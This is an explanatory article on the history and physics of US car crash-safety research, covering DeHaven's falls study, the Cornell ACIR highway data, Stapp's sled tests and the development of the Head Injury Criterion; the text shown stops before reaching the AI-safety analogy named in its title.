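# Car crash-safety research before and after the 1966 US safety law, and its use as an analogy for AI safety

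## What is crashworthiness, and how did it differ from the older idea of road safety?

Crashworthiness is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, as distinct from how well it avoids one. In the United States, research on it began in the 1940s and 1950s, mostly outside the car companies, in university groups and military laboratories with small budgets. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act) then brought binding federal standards for new vehicles and federal money for the research. People concerned with AI safety have since cited this history as a precedent, and others have rejected the comparison.

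Road crashes killed about 49,000 people in the United States in 1965. Senators used that figure at the time, along with 3.6 million non-fatal injuries, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings*. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists a lower total of 47,089. Part of the gap is probably due to definitions, since the counts from before 1975 now follow a newer definition of a fatal crash, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Motor Vehicle Safety Data*. Injuries were much harder to count than deaths. For 1957, the National Safety Council, the private body whose statistics nearly everyone used, reported 1.4 million injuries, while the US Public Health Service reported nearer 5 million, according to the highway historian Weingroff's *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in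 Highway Safety*.

### The three Es

From the 1920s to the 1960s, road safety in America meant preventing crashes through "the three Es" of engineering, enforcement and education. President Truman recommended all three to a conference of 2,000 officials and civic leaders in 1946. The conference's Action Program spelled them out as better highway design, uniform traffic laws and more policing of them, stricter driver licensing, safety lessons in schools and a large publicity campaign. "Engineering" could have included the car, but Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the best-known critic of the carmakers, complained that in practice enforcement and education were aimed at the motorist and engineering at the highway.

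Safe Driving Day shows the educational approach to road safety at its most hopeful. President Eisenhower's traffic safety committee spent ten days in late 1955 preparing the public for December 1, which it hoped would pass without a single accident. Weingroff reports that 89 people died on the roads that day, compared with 81 on the comparable day of 1954. The result disappointed the organisers, though one day's count proves very little either way.

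The evidence for the three Es was uneven, though road engineering had good data behind it. At the end of the 1950s the federal Bureau of Public Roads compared accident data from 30 states and found that highways with fully controlled access, where traffic joins and leaves only at interchanges, had accident and fatality rates a third to a half of those on roads without it. The bureau found no proof that publicity campaigns or adult driving classes worked, and it thought that tests meant to screen out bad drivers would also reject many safe ones. Defenders of the approach could point to a fall of about 80 percent in deaths per mile driven between the early 1920s and the late 1950s, a figure that Quillette's *Lessons for Big Tech from Ralph Nader's 'Sack of Detroit'* cites in their favour. Nobody had worked out how much of that fall was due to the three Es and how much to better medicine or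 other causes.

The historian Peter Norton, in *Four Paradigms* (2015), warns against judging one era's traffic safety by another's standards. He calls the thinking of this period the "Control" paradigm and its successor "Crashworthiness", which the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States* dates to the 1960s.

### Accepting that crashes will happen

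Crashworthiness, the newer idea, accepts that some drivers will always make mistakes. In *The American Automobile Designed for Death?*, Nader (1958) argued that one can list the causes of accidents forever, from the birth rate to a driver's sideways glance, without getting any closer to a remedy. He proposed asking instead which avoidable causes contribute to deaths and injuries. By that standard, the sharp edge that a passenger's head strikes is as much a cause as the driver's glance, and it is much easier to remove.

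Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former aide to the governor of New York, also argued in 1959 that it would be easier to change cars than drivers. Perhaps a dozen people controlled the design of the country's cars, while no one had a reliable way to change the behavior of its eighty million drivers, who varied widely in temperament.

There was also some evidence about speed, the favourite target of enforcement. Nader's article "The Safe Car You Can't Buy" (*The Nation*, April 1959; online at Center for Auto Safety, 2016) drew on a Cornell University sample of 3,203 cars in crashes that had injured someone. The average speed at impact was 27 mph on urban roads and 41 mph on rural ones. The Cornell researchers calculated that even if every driver kept below 60 mph, 73 percent of the dangerous and fatal injuries would still occur. Nader took this to show how little speed control could do. But it also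 implies that a perfectly enforced limit would have prevented about a quarter of these injuries, a substantial share, though no police force was going to enforce it perfectly.

The car industry thought this argument defeatist. John Gordon, the president of General Motors, told the National Safety Congress in 1961 that giving up on teaching drivers in order to make collisions harmless was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking." The charge of defeatism seems unfair, because designing for crashes does not require anyone to stop preventing them. William Haddon, the physician who became the first head of the federal safety agency, divided the problem into pre-crash, crash and post-crash phases and wanted work on all three, in a text published by the automotive-medicine association AAAM (2021). Whether the idea was wishful thinking depends on how well design can protect a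 body in a crash, which is partly a question of physics.

### The first and second collision

Injury researchers found it useful to treat a crash as two collisions. In the first, the car hits something, such as another car, a tree or a wall. In the second, a fraction of a second later, the occupant hits the inside of the car, or goes out through an open door and hits the road. Nader held that the second collision "does the killing and injuring". That is a little too strong, since a car body can also collapse onto the people inside it. The idea appealed to doctors because they saw injuries from steering wheels and windshields every day but usually did not know what had happened on the road.

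The second collision matters so much because of stopping distance. A body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². To bring it to rest, a force F acting over a distance d has to do the same amount of work, so Fd = ½mv². Dividing by the mass gives the deceleration:

a = v²/(2d)

The speed is fixed by the time the crash begins. What a designer can still change is d, and doubling d halves the deceleration.

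If a car hits a wall at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a little above the average urban impact speed in the Cornell sample, its front end might crush by 0.6 m. An occupant belted firmly to the car stops over the same 0.6 m, decelerating at 13.4²/(2 × 0.6), or about 150 m/s². This is about 15 g, where one g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s².

An unbelted occupant keeps moving at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) while the car slows down around them. If they have 0.6 m of free space in front of them, they reach the dashboard at full speed just as the car comes to rest, so the crushing of the front end has not slowed them at all. (Someone sitting closer hits the dashboard sooner and at a somewhat lower relative speed.) They then have to stop in whatever distance the dashboard and their own body will give. If that is 5 cm, the deceleration is 13.4²/(2 × 0.05), or about 183 g, which is twelve times that of a belted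 occupant in the same crash.

The table shows these two cases and two illustrative ones between them. The force is for a 75 kg person, assuming the whole body stops together.

| Stopping distance | What might provide it | Deceleration | Time to stop | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | Hard dashboard | 183 g | 7 ms | 135 kN |
| 10 cm | The same with 5 cm of crushable padding | 92 g | 15 ms | 67 kN |
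| 20 cm | Steering column that shortens under load | 46 g | 30 ms | 34 kN |
| 60 cm | Belt, plus the crush of the car's front | 15 g | 90 ms | 11 kN |

Nave's *Force on Driver in Example Car Crash* gives a similar example, in which the car stops in 1 ft. A driver without a belt stops in 0.2 ft, at about 150 g, while a driver whose belt stretches by 0.5 ft stops in 1.5 ft, at about 20 g. In the companion example, *Non-Stretching Seatbelt*, a rigid belt gives about 30 g. A belt that stretches somewhat is therefore better than a rigid one, as long as the occupant has room to move forward without hitting anything.

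All of these figures assume constant deceleration. In real crashes, deceleration varies, with peaks well above the average. Injury also depends on how long the load lasts, which part of the body takes it and how large an area it is spread over. In the 1950s, researchers were still working out human tolerance, meaning how much load a body can bear.

### What each safety feature does

A seat belt ties the occupant to the car early in the crash, so they share the car's stopping distance. It also keeps them inside.

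**Crushable structure** supplies that distance. The front of the car has to crumple while the passenger compartment keeps its shape, which is harder to build than a car that is stiff all over. A very stiff front end may look less damaged after a crash, but it stops the occupants more abruptly.

**Padding** protects occupants who still hit the interior. It adds a few centimetres of stopping distance, which matters a lot when there were only five to begin with. It also spreads the force, whereas a head that hits a pointed knob takes the whole load on a coin-sized patch of skull. Hugh DeHaven, who founded the Cornell work, had noticed both effects in people who survived falls from great heights.

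A **collapsible steering column** protects the driver's chest in the way padding protects the head, by giving it more distance in which to stop. The older column was a rigid steel shaft pointing at the driver, and in a frontal crash the driver's chest stopped against the end of it. Carmakers introduced columns that shorten under load in 1967 and 1968, and the statistician Charles Kahane later found that they cut an unbelted driver's risk of death by 12.1 percent. That is much less than the arithmetic of stopping distance might suggest, presumably because drivers die in many kinds of crash in which the column plays no part.

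The formula also bears on Gordon's charge of wishful thinking. For a given stopping distance, deceleration rises with the square of speed. A belted occupant with 0.6 m to stop in undergoes about 61 g at 60 mph, compared with 15 g at 30 mph. Bringing that back down to 15 g would take a stopping distance of 2.4 m, more than any plausible crushing of the front could provide. Design can therefore do a lot at the speeds of most crashes in the Cornell sample but progressively less at higher speeds, so the older programme of slower traffic and better roads still has much to contribute.

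### Inside a car of the 1950s

The typical American car of the period did almost nothing to lengthen its occupants' stopping distance in a crash. According to the historian Heitmann's *Automobile Safety*, it had hard protrusions on the dashboard, no seat belts, a steering column that would not collapse, doors that opened on impact and windshield glass that shattered easily. Nader adds weakly anchored seats, a sharp-edged mirror at head height and a glove-compartment door that could drop open in a crash and expose a child to its edge. Bumpers absorbed little shock. Roofs had become so flimsy that two investigators peeled one off a new 1952 car with gloved hands. Dr. C. Hunter Shelden wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that it was surprising that anyone escaped a crash without serious injury.

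Nader and Shelden were campaigning and chose their examples accordingly, but Heitmann, who was not campaigning, gives much the same list. From the middle of the decade, several carmakers did offer belts and some padding, often as extras. Nader's estimate that safer design and restraints would save 20,000 to 30,000 lives a year deserves more caution, because it would have meant preventing more than half of all road deaths, and few if any such cars were yet on the road.

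### Undone science

Sociologists call research "undone science" when people outside powerful institutions want it but those institutions leave it unfunded or unfinished. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) developed the concept from work by Edward Woodhouse and colleagues (2002) and David Hess (2007). It argues that this research goes undone because elites set the agenda for public and private research money and, since research is expensive, knowledge tends to grow where it suits their interests.

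Crash injury before 1966 looks like a good example. Doctors, some officials and a few engineers wanted to know what hurt people in cars, but the companies with the most money and engineers left much of the work to others. Nader estimated that the independent groups' work cost less than $5 million in all. He also thought the researchers kept their "private disgust" with the industry to themselves because they needed its cooperation. This is close to what Frickel and colleagues would predict, since they note that scientists who do finish such research may lose standing for it.

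The fit is not perfect, though. Frickel and colleagues describe only a tendency, which leaves room for research that elites do not favour, and researchers did do a fair amount of crash research. Much of the complaint in the 1950s was that manufacturers did not use findings they already had. Shelden wrote that the design changes were already known and that the programme stopped there. Yet in the same years some investigators told a House subcommittee that it should wait for more basic research before acting, and Nader was impatient with them.

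## How did researchers first find out what injures people in car crashes?

The first useful evidence came from an air collision and from people who had fallen off buildings. Hugh DeHaven, who later founded the Cornell crash studies, was training as a pilot with the Canadian Royal Flying Corps in 1917 when another training aircraft hit his in mid-air. Ramsey (2015), in *Hugh De Haven (1895-1980)*, describes him as the only survivor, with serious injuries to his abdomen and legs. DeHaven looked at the wreckage and blamed his worst injuries on the pointed buckle of his safety belt. Other airmen at the time put such escapes down to luck. He spent the rest of his service collecting the bodies of casualties, and kept seeing injuries that he thought better engineering could have prevented.

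Hugh DeHaven had no degree and, for more than two decades, no research post. He worked as an inventor until 1933, and returned to the subject after seeing a car accident in 1935 that badly injured the driver's face. He dropped eggs onto foam from 10 feet and studied people at Bellevue Hospital in New York who had hurt their heads in falls. (Nader, in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety*, puts the hospital work much earlier, around 1918.) DeHaven reckoned that hitting something solid at 15 mph could injure a head. He later found that hitting a surface at 50 mph put less force on the head than slipping on ice, as long as the surface dented by five or six inches.

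By the stopping-distance formula, a head that stops from 50 mph in 5.5 inches (14 cm) undergoes about 180 g. A head that hits ice at 12 mph and stops in half a centimetre undergoes about 290 g, because the stopping distance is so much shorter.

### The falls study

DeHaven looked for people who had already fallen from heights, since he could not test such falls on people. He used newspaper clippings to find eight cases with enough detail to analyse. His study of these falls, which ranged from 50 to 150 feet, appeared in the journal *War Medicine* in 1942.

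The method needs only two distances. The height of the fall, h, gives the speed at landing, since v² = 2gh if one ignores air resistance. The depth of the dent gives the stopping distance, d. Putting the first into a = v²/(2d) leaves

a/g = h/d

so someone who falls 55 feet and stops in 4 inches undergoes an average of 165 g. A woman of 42 did almost exactly this. She jumped from a sixth floor, landed on her left side and back in well-packed garden soil, left a hollow 4 inches deep and got up unhurt. *Newsweek*'s summary of the study, which Weird Universe's *Longest fall without a parachute* reproduces, gives her landing speed as 37 mph. That is a little below the 41 mph of a fall without air resistance, and it brings the average down to about 137 g.

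Another woman fell seventeen floors onto a metal ventilator box and crushed it by 18 inches. She broke both arms and a leg, then sat up and asked to go back to her room. *Newsweek* reported a force of more than 200 g. Stopping within 18 inches after a fall of roughly 150 feet produces an average of only about 100 g, so *Newsweek*'s figure is probably the peak. Metal tends to resist more as it crumples, and if the resistance grows in proportion to the depth of the dent, the peak is twice the average.

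In all these cases the blow fell on a large area of the body and something underneath gave way. DeHaven concluded that a person can withstand about 200 g for a very short time if the force acts across the body rather than from head to foot. He thought it reasonable to assume that reducing the impact and spreading the pressure could make aircraft and car crashes far more survivable.

The unbelted occupant in the earlier worked example hits the dashboard at 183 g, which is under DeHaven's 200 g limit, yet that crash could easily be fatal. A car occupant takes the load on the face or breastbone, while the woman in the garden took it along her whole side.

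Everyone in DeHaven's sample lived, so it can't show how likely a person is to survive a fall. *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet*, a much later case report, cites a study of 287 people who had fallen, in which nobody survived a fall of eight storeys or more. In an excerpt from *Applied Minds* on Scroll.in, Guru Madhavan grants that purists would call DeHaven's subjects anomalous, and adds that some people called DeHaven a crackpot. But DeHaven was asking what a body can withstand, and a single well-measured survivor is evidence of that. His measurements seem to be a greater weakness than his sample, since they rest on dents and witnesses' accounts.

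Later work supported DeHaven. Snyder's *Human survivability of extreme impacts in free fall* (1963) took the same approach to 137 survivors, aged 18 months to 91 years, who had hit the ground at up to 79 mph. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* credits DeHaven as the first to treat injury quantitatively as an exchange of energy, and cites the Air Force doctor John Stapp's rocket-sled rides as confirmation.

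### Aircraft crashes and the packaging principle

The falls study won DeHaven the support of academic physiologists, and Cornell University Medical College in New York housed his Crash Injury Research project. The project probably began in 1942, the year given by the Medical Center Archives of NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell. Ramsey and SNAC's archival record, *Cornell University. Medical College. Crash Injury Research Project*, both give March of that year. Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for the federal safety agency, dates the project to 1940.

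As late as 1941, the Chief Medical Examiner of New York held that nobody could generalise from one person's injuries to another's because no two people were alike. DeHaven responded by collecting many cases on a standard form, coding them and looking for patterns. *Safety in accidents* (Gangloff, 2013) describes him as convinced that such statistics would let engineers remove the dangerous parts of a design, and he lobbied aircraft and car manufacturers to use the statistics.

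In 1953 DeHaven, Boris Tourin and Salvatore Macri reported on 1,039 survivors of light-plane crashes. They studied the effects of safety belts because many people feared that the belts themselves would cause injuries. They found that belts protected their wearers. Edward Dye of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, a separate body in Buffalo, summed up the Cornell aircraft data by calling injury from a belt "so rare as to be practically non-existent". The restriction to survivors does matter here, because the sample could not include anyone whom a belt had killed. The study is therefore good evidence against common belt injuries but weaker evidence against rare fatal ones. Car safety specialists nevertheless took the results as applying directly to cars.

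DeHaven applied the lesson to cars by comparing them with packaging. He pointed out that a good package does not spill its contents or collapse onto them, and that it has interior packing to keep them from striking its walls. He added that a packaging engineer would not test a case by dropping it a few inches. The cars of the 1950s failed badly by these standards. DeHaven also compared the human head to a ten-pound sledgehammer, which will dent a light metal panel but must give way against a solid one. He also received a patent for a combined lap and shoulder belt in 1955, a year after he retired.

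### Police officers and doctors as data collectors

Nobody had comparable records for cars until Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police began gathering them in 1949. Police accident reports usually recorded how a crash had happened and who was to blame, but Paul had officers also describe the occupants' injuries in detail. He covered only deaths in crashes that people might have survived. Even this narrow sample showed a pattern of people dying from being thrown out of the car or hitting particular parts of its interior.

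DeHaven saw the value of this, and his project began working with the Indiana police in 1951. According to Ronan, the insurer Liberty Mutual and Hickok, a leading maker of seat belts, asked Cornell that same year to study how car crashes injure people. This led to Automotive Crash Injury Research (ACIR), which accounts date to 1952 or 1953. ACIR began collecting data in 1953 in selected counties of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina. It covered injuries of every severity as well as deaths.

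In *How To Cut the Highway Toll in Half* (1960), Bross explained that to enter the sample, a crash had to happen in a designated district, be investigated by state troopers, and injure someone in the car. The trooper filled in a form on the speed, the type of collision and where each person sat, and photographed the car. The doctor who treated the injured filled in a second form on the nature and severity of each injury. Staff at Cornell matched the two forms, checked them for errors and omissions, and put the results on punchcards. By May 1956 ACIR had usable reports on 3,261 cars and 7,337 occupants, from 14 states and the city of Minneapolis.

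Its first results came out in 1954 and were about doors. Garrett later recalled in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* that one or both front doors had opened in about 44 percent of the cars. ACIR estimated that about 20 percent of crash victims were injured because they were thrown out, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Most people had believed that being thrown out was safer than staying in the car, and the phrase "thrown clear" implied that the person would otherwise have died.

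John Moore, who succeeded DeHaven as director, gave fuller figures in A/V Geeks' *On Impact* (1956), a film the American Medical Association made with Ford's cooperation. Of the people thrown out of the car, 54 percent had moderate to fatal injuries, compared with 24 percent of those who stayed inside. Among those who stayed inside, the steering wheel hurt 40 percent of the injured drivers, and the instrument panel hurt about 38 percent of passengers in the right front seat.

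### Did ejection do the harm, or the crash?

A violent crash is more likely both to burst a door open and to kill, so people thrown out of cars would die more often even if ejection itself were harmless. Tourin, in *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities*, took up this problem in 1958. In his raw data 12.1 percent of ejected occupants died, compared with 2.5 percent of the others, a ratio of nearly five. He then sorted the crashes into five grades of severity, judged by the forces involved and the damage to the car. These are his counts, with the percentages worked out:

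| Severity of crash | Share of occupants ejected | Deaths among those who stayed in | Deaths among those ejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 6% | 0 of 436 | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Moderate | 8% | 7 of 2,025 (0.3%) | 8 of 183 (4%) |
| Moderately severe | 13% | 21 of 2,276 (0.9%) | 31 of 351 (9%) |
| Severe | 25% | 75 of 868 (9%) | 44 of 283 (16%) |
| Extreme | 37% | 44 of 166 (27%) | 37 of 96 (39%) |

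The suspicion was partly right, since ejection was about six times as common in the worst crashes as in the mildest. But ejected occupants did worse at every level of crash severity. The gap was widest in crashes of medium severity, where nearly everyone who stayed inside survived, and narrower in the most extreme crashes, where staying inside was deadly too.

Tourin estimated how many of the ejected people would have died if they had faced the same risk as people who stayed inside, in the same seat and in equally severe crashes. In moderately severe crashes, for example, 6 of the 578 right-front passengers who stayed inside died. At that rate, about 1.2 of the 115 who were ejected from that seat would have died (115 × 6/578), but 14 did. Across all seats and levels of severity, he expected 53 deaths among the ejected and observed 121. Preventing ejection would therefore have saved 68 of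 the 268 people who died in the sample, or about 25 percent.

His table gives 2.27 expected deaths for right-front passengers in extreme crashes, but his method yields 6.81. Correcting this entry and some small roundings raises the expected total to about 58 and lowers the saving to between 23 and 24 percent, which hardly affects the argument. With or without these corrections, the ratio of the adjusted risk for ejected occupants to that for the others is a little over two, less than half the raw ratio.

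Five grades of severity are coarse, and some of the remaining difference may come from worse crashes within each grade. Bross made a finer comparison across 180 combinations of collision type, speed and seat. He found no significant advantage to ejection in any of them, though many contained few cases. The result was clearest in rollovers, where about 14 percent of the people thrown through doors died, compared with 0.8 percent of those who stayed in the car. Rollovers accounted for about half of all deaths among ejected occupants.

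### What the sample could not show

ACIR's sample was almost entirely rural because state troopers patrol country roads. It had about 25 rural deaths for every urban one, whereas the national ratio was a little over six to one. Tourin allowed for this in his national estimate by applying his full 25 percent to the 20,528 car occupants who died each year on rural roads and assuming a saving of only 10 percent for the 3,150 who died in towns. This came to about 5,500 lives saved a year. The 10 percent was a guess, but there were too few urban deaths for it to change the total much.

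The rule that someone had to be hurt is a bigger problem. If a belt or a padded dashboard kept everyone in a crash unhurt, the crash never entered Cornell's sample, so the sample tended to miss a safety feature's best successes. The rule probably also made staying inside the car look more dangerous than it was, since a lone driver who stayed in and escaped unhurt was not counted. This bias works against ACIR's main conclusion, so it is little reason to doubt that conclusion.

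An independent study found a smaller role for ejection. Huelke and Gikas (1966), in *Ejection*, investigated 139 fatal crashes at the scene and attributed 48 of 177 deaths, or 27 percent, to ejection. In Tourin's sample, 45 percent of the dead had been ejected, but that figure includes some people who would have died anyway, and his cars all had the older, weaker door locks. Huelke and Gikas still ranked ejection as the leading cause of death.

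Others predicted that universal seat belts would cut deaths by 35 to 50 percent, but Moore was careful about what such data could support and declined to give a figure. He called belts the most fundamental device available "while we wait for refinements". A joint study by ACIR and California in 1960 estimated that belts reduced major and fatal injuries by about 35 percent. It also found that only about 3 percent of 54,000 cars in crashes had belts, and that only a third of the occupants who had a belt were wearing it.

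### From the highway to the laboratory and back

With door locks, ACIR could follow a finding through to its effect on injuries. American carmakers introduced stronger locks on their 1956 models, and Garrett compared 5,529 of the newer cars with 8,606 older ones, all from crashes that injured someone. Under similar crash conditions, doors opened 33 percent less often in the newer cars, and ejection fell by 40 percent. Dangerous and fatal injuries fell by 12 percent. He estimated that the new locks would save about 1,800 lives a year if every car had them, about a third of what perfect locks would save.

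Moore had sounded more hopeful in the 1956 film, crediting some designs with a 60 percent reduction in door openings, excluding rollovers. The new locks had done well in laboratory tests, but Bross reported an improvement of only about 25 percent in rollovers on the road. He suggested that laboratories could not easily reproduce the forces of a rollover, and that the fashion for hardtops had weakened the tops of cars just as the locks improved. Garrett also noticed that the people still thrown from newer cars had worse injuries than those thrown from older ones, because the new locks were holding mostly in the milder crashes.

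Laboratories could measure the forces during a crash, which were missing from the highway data. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had crash-tested aircraft during the war and then turned to cars. It recorded the tests with electronic instruments and high-speed film, as described in *Automobile Crash Safety Research* (1953), a report for Liberty Mutual now held by The Henry Ford. The University of California's Institute of Transportation and Traffic Engineering also ran a car crash research programme. SafetyLit, a bibliography, lists a 1953 paper by Mathewson on rapid-deceleration tests of a belt worn across the chest.

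Liberty Mutual then paid for the Cornell-Liberty safety car, a demonstration vehicle that sources date to 1956 or 1957. It was meant to apply the research to a complete car, at a time when the Cornell work was pointing to better door locks, energy-absorbing steering wheels, padded dashboards and seat belts. The car attracted national publicity. It could show that such a car could be built, although a single vehicle could not add to the injury statistics.

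### Who paid for the research

The armed forces funded crash research because car crashes were injuring many of their own people. The Air Force found that car crashes were the main cause of admission to its hospitals. A naval officer in the 1956 film reported that during the Korean War motor accidents put twice as many sailors and marines on the sick list as the enemy did. ACIR's main sponsor was a commission of the Armed Forces Epidemiological Board, with money from the Surgeon General of the Army, and the National Institutes of Health later contributed. The Air Force also set up its own car crash programme under Stapp and gave contracts for crash tests to the universities of California and Minnesota. In the spring of 1955 the Epidemiological Board recommended seat belts for all military ground vehicles, based on Cornell's results.

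The private backers, Liberty Mutual and Hickok, both stood to gain financially, Liberty Mutual by paying fewer claims if cars became safer and Hickok by selling more seat belts. Hickok's involvement is a fair reason to check findings in favour of belts carefully, but ACIR's strongest result, which was about ejection, came from comparing people who mostly had no belts.

ACIR's budget was small. Ronan reports that Ford and Chrysler gave it $600,000 from 1955 through 1957, half its budget. The project therefore cost about $400,000 a year, of which roughly $200,000 came from outside the car industry. Nader later wrote that Cornell had worked on "a tiny budget supplied by the U.S. government", which is fair for the early years but leaves out the carmakers' contributions from 1955.

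## How is a human body's tolerance turned into a crash test?

Cornell's highway records showed which parts of a car injured people, but not how hard a blow has to be to injure someone. An engineer testing a new dashboard needs to know that, and also needs a dummy that can take a passenger's place and measure the blow. Researchers spent about thirty years on these two problems, from the first Air Force sled runs in 1947 to General Motors' Hybrid III dummy in 1976.

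### Stapp's sled rides

Stapp, the Air Force doctor, wanted to know how much deceleration a pilot could survive. The Air Force paid for a rocket-powered sled that ran along a track until brakes stopped it at the far end. On its first run, in April 1947, the sled carried only ballast and came off the rails. Volunteers rode it facing backwards from December 1947 and facing forwards from August 1949, and by June 1951 they had made 74 runs.

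In Time's *The Fastest Man on Earth*, Stapp recalled that "the men at the mahogany desks" had believed nobody could take more than 18 g. By May 1948 he had taken 16 rides himself, at up to 35 g. When a 35 g run left one volunteer with signs of shock, Stapp repeated it on himself. The Air Force later raised its strength requirement for fighter seats to 32 g.

On his last ride, in December 1954, Stapp reached 632 mph and stopped in about 1.1 seconds. Most accounts give a peak of 46.2 g, while the NASA history *Multiple G* gives 35 to 40 g. The average matters more than the peak, and it was about 26 g. The belted occupant in the earlier worked example took 15 g for less than a tenth of a second. Over the years Stapp broke ribs, broke a wrist twice and temporarily lost his sight from bleeding in the retinas, but he had no permanent injury.

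The rides showed that a firmly restrained body can withstand much more than a 30 mph crash into a wall. They could not show what happens to an unbelted driver, because Stapp wore an elaborate harness and his head hit nothing. They also did not settle where acceleration should be measured. In 1958 Captain Eli Beeding rode a shorter track facing backwards, and a sensor on his chest recorded 83 g while the one on the sled recorded about 40 g.

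### Wayne State's cadavers, animals and volunteers

Research on the head's tolerance came mainly from Wayne State University in Detroit, and Ford paid for an important part of it. *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards* (Fenner, Thomas and colleagues, 2005) records that Ford commissioned the university in 1954 to find out how hard a forehead could hit a steel block. Researchers dropped isolated cadaver heads and whole embalmed cadavers, recorded the acceleration and looked for fractures.

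A dead brain cannot lose consciousness, so these drops could not reveal concussion directly. The Wayne State team, led by E. S. Gurdjian, therefore relied on observations of patients. About 80 percent of those with concussion also had a simple skull fracture, according to *Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that issues the safety standards. Gurdjian's team concluded that the load that cracks a skull is a fair guide to the load that injures the brain. This inference is weak because hospitals of the time presumably saw few people with mild concussions, who are the least likely to have a fracture.

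Lawrence Patrick, a Wayne State professor, used himself as a test subject and said the work left him "a little sore". He took about 400 sled rides and let a 50-pound pendulum strike his breastbone to simulate hitting a steering column. He and his students also took blows to the face from a powered hammer.

No single kind of subject was enough, as Eppinger and colleagues explain:

| Subject | What it can show | Main limits |
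|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | How a living body moves under load | Tests stop short of injury; most volunteers were military men |
| Cadavers | The load that breaks bone or tears tissue | No muscle tension or blood pressure; tissue decays; most were older men |
| Animals | Injury in living tissue, including concussion | Results need converting to human size and anatomy |
| Reconstructed crashes | Real injuries to real people | Investigators have to estimate the forces |

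### The ethics of the tests

Volunteers could refuse in principle, but this was harder for a student whose professor ran the experiment or an airman whose colonel did. Both Patrick and Stapp, however, underwent the harshest tests themselves.

Objections to cadaver tests came mainly from religious groups. The best-known defender of the tests is Albert King, who directed Wayne State's bioengineering centre. He calculated in 1995 that design changes based on cadaver research were saving about 8,500 lives a year. That figure probably overstates the contribution of cadaver research, since much of the early evidence for seat belts came from people who had survived crashes. But it is hard to see how else researchers could have learned what load breaks a living person's ribs without injuring people.

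Animals raised a harder problem because they feel pain and cannot consent. Researchers sent chimpanzees down the rocket track, where one survived 247 g for a millisecond, and swung anaesthetised pigs into steering wheels. Researchers at the University of Michigan used baboons in crash tests as late as 1978. Animal-welfare groups protested, and General Motors stopped its live-animal tests in 1993. The case for using animals was strongest for studying concussion, which requires a living brain, and much weaker for fractures. King (2000) argues in *Fundamentals of Impact Biomechanics* that developing a better head-injury measure still requires more animal research, which ethical concerns limit.

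### The Wayne State Tolerance Curve

Herbert Lissner and colleagues at Wayne State published the first version of the tolerance curve in 1960. It plots the head's average acceleration against the duration of the blow, and blows above the curve are likely to cause concussion. The data for the shortest blows, which last a few milliseconds, came from fractures in cadavers, and the data for the longest came from volunteers' sled rides. Concussed animals provided further points. King writes that the curve rested on "very few data points" and that the instruments were questionable, though Japanese experiments on monkeys later supported it.

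The curve falls as duration rises because tissue takes time to deform. A very short blow ends before the brain has moved far against the skull, so the head can tolerate a high acceleration. A longer blow at the same acceleration stretches the tissue further. Once the tissue has stretched about as far as that acceleration can stretch it, extra time adds little harm, so the curve should flatten out.

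### From the curve to the Head Injury Criterion

A curve for average acceleration is awkward to apply to a real crash, in which the acceleration changes from one millisecond to the next. Charles Gadd of General Motors proposed a solution in 1966. On logarithmic scales the curve is close to a straight line, and that line corresponds to

a^2.5 × T = 1,000

where a is the acceleration in g and T the duration in seconds. By this rule a head can take 100 g for 10 ms, 60 g for 36 ms or 40 g for 100 ms. For a changing acceleration, Gadd added up the contributions of each instant:

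Severity Index = ∫ a^2.5 dt

A score above 1,000 counted as dangerous. The exponent makes the index sensitive to how abruptly the head stops. With an exponent of 1, the integral would give only the change in speed, so a head stopping from 20 mph would score the same on concrete as on a pillow. With the exponent of 2.5, doubling the stopping distance from a given speed halves the acceleration and doubles the duration, which cuts the score by about 65 percent.

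Stapp's last ride shows the weakness of the straight line. He decelerated at about 25 g for 1.1 seconds, which gives an index of 3,125 × 1.1, or roughly 3,400. That is more than three times the limit, yet he had no lasting injury. (This uses the sled's deceleration; his head's would have differed somewhat.) The index keeps rising with duration long after the real curve should have flattened.

John Versace of Ford proposed a revision in 1971 that was meant to deal better with long, gentle pulses, and NHTSA turned it into the Head Injury Criterion, or HIC:

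HIC = maximum over t₁ and t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

A computer tries every pair of start and end times in the recording and keeps the highest result. But for a steady pulse this gives the same answer as Gadd's index, so it does not solve the problem of Stapp's ride. Limiting the length of the time window does solve it, and in 1986 NHTSA proposed a maximum of 36 ms. Even if Stapp's head had stayed at 46.2 g for all 36 ms, the result would have been only about 520.

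NHTSA had also considered capping the window at 17 ms. It rejected the idea partly because the failure rate in the available crash tests would have dropped from 46 to 35 percent if the limit had stayed at 1,000. In 1999 it proposed a 15 ms window and reducing the limit to 700, as the American carmakers' association had suggested. According to Fenner and colleagues, the new limit entered the US standard in 2000.

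Two steady pulses show the effect of the change. A pulse of 60 g for 36 ms gives 60^2.5 × 0.036 = 27,885 × 0.036, or about 1,004. A pulse of 80 g for 15 ms gives 80^2.5 × 0.015 = 57,243 × 0.015, or about 859.

| Pulse | 36 ms window, limit 1,000 | 15 ms window, limit 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g for 36 ms | 1,004 (just fails) | 418 (passes) |
| 80 g for 15 ms | 859 (passes) | 859 (fails) |

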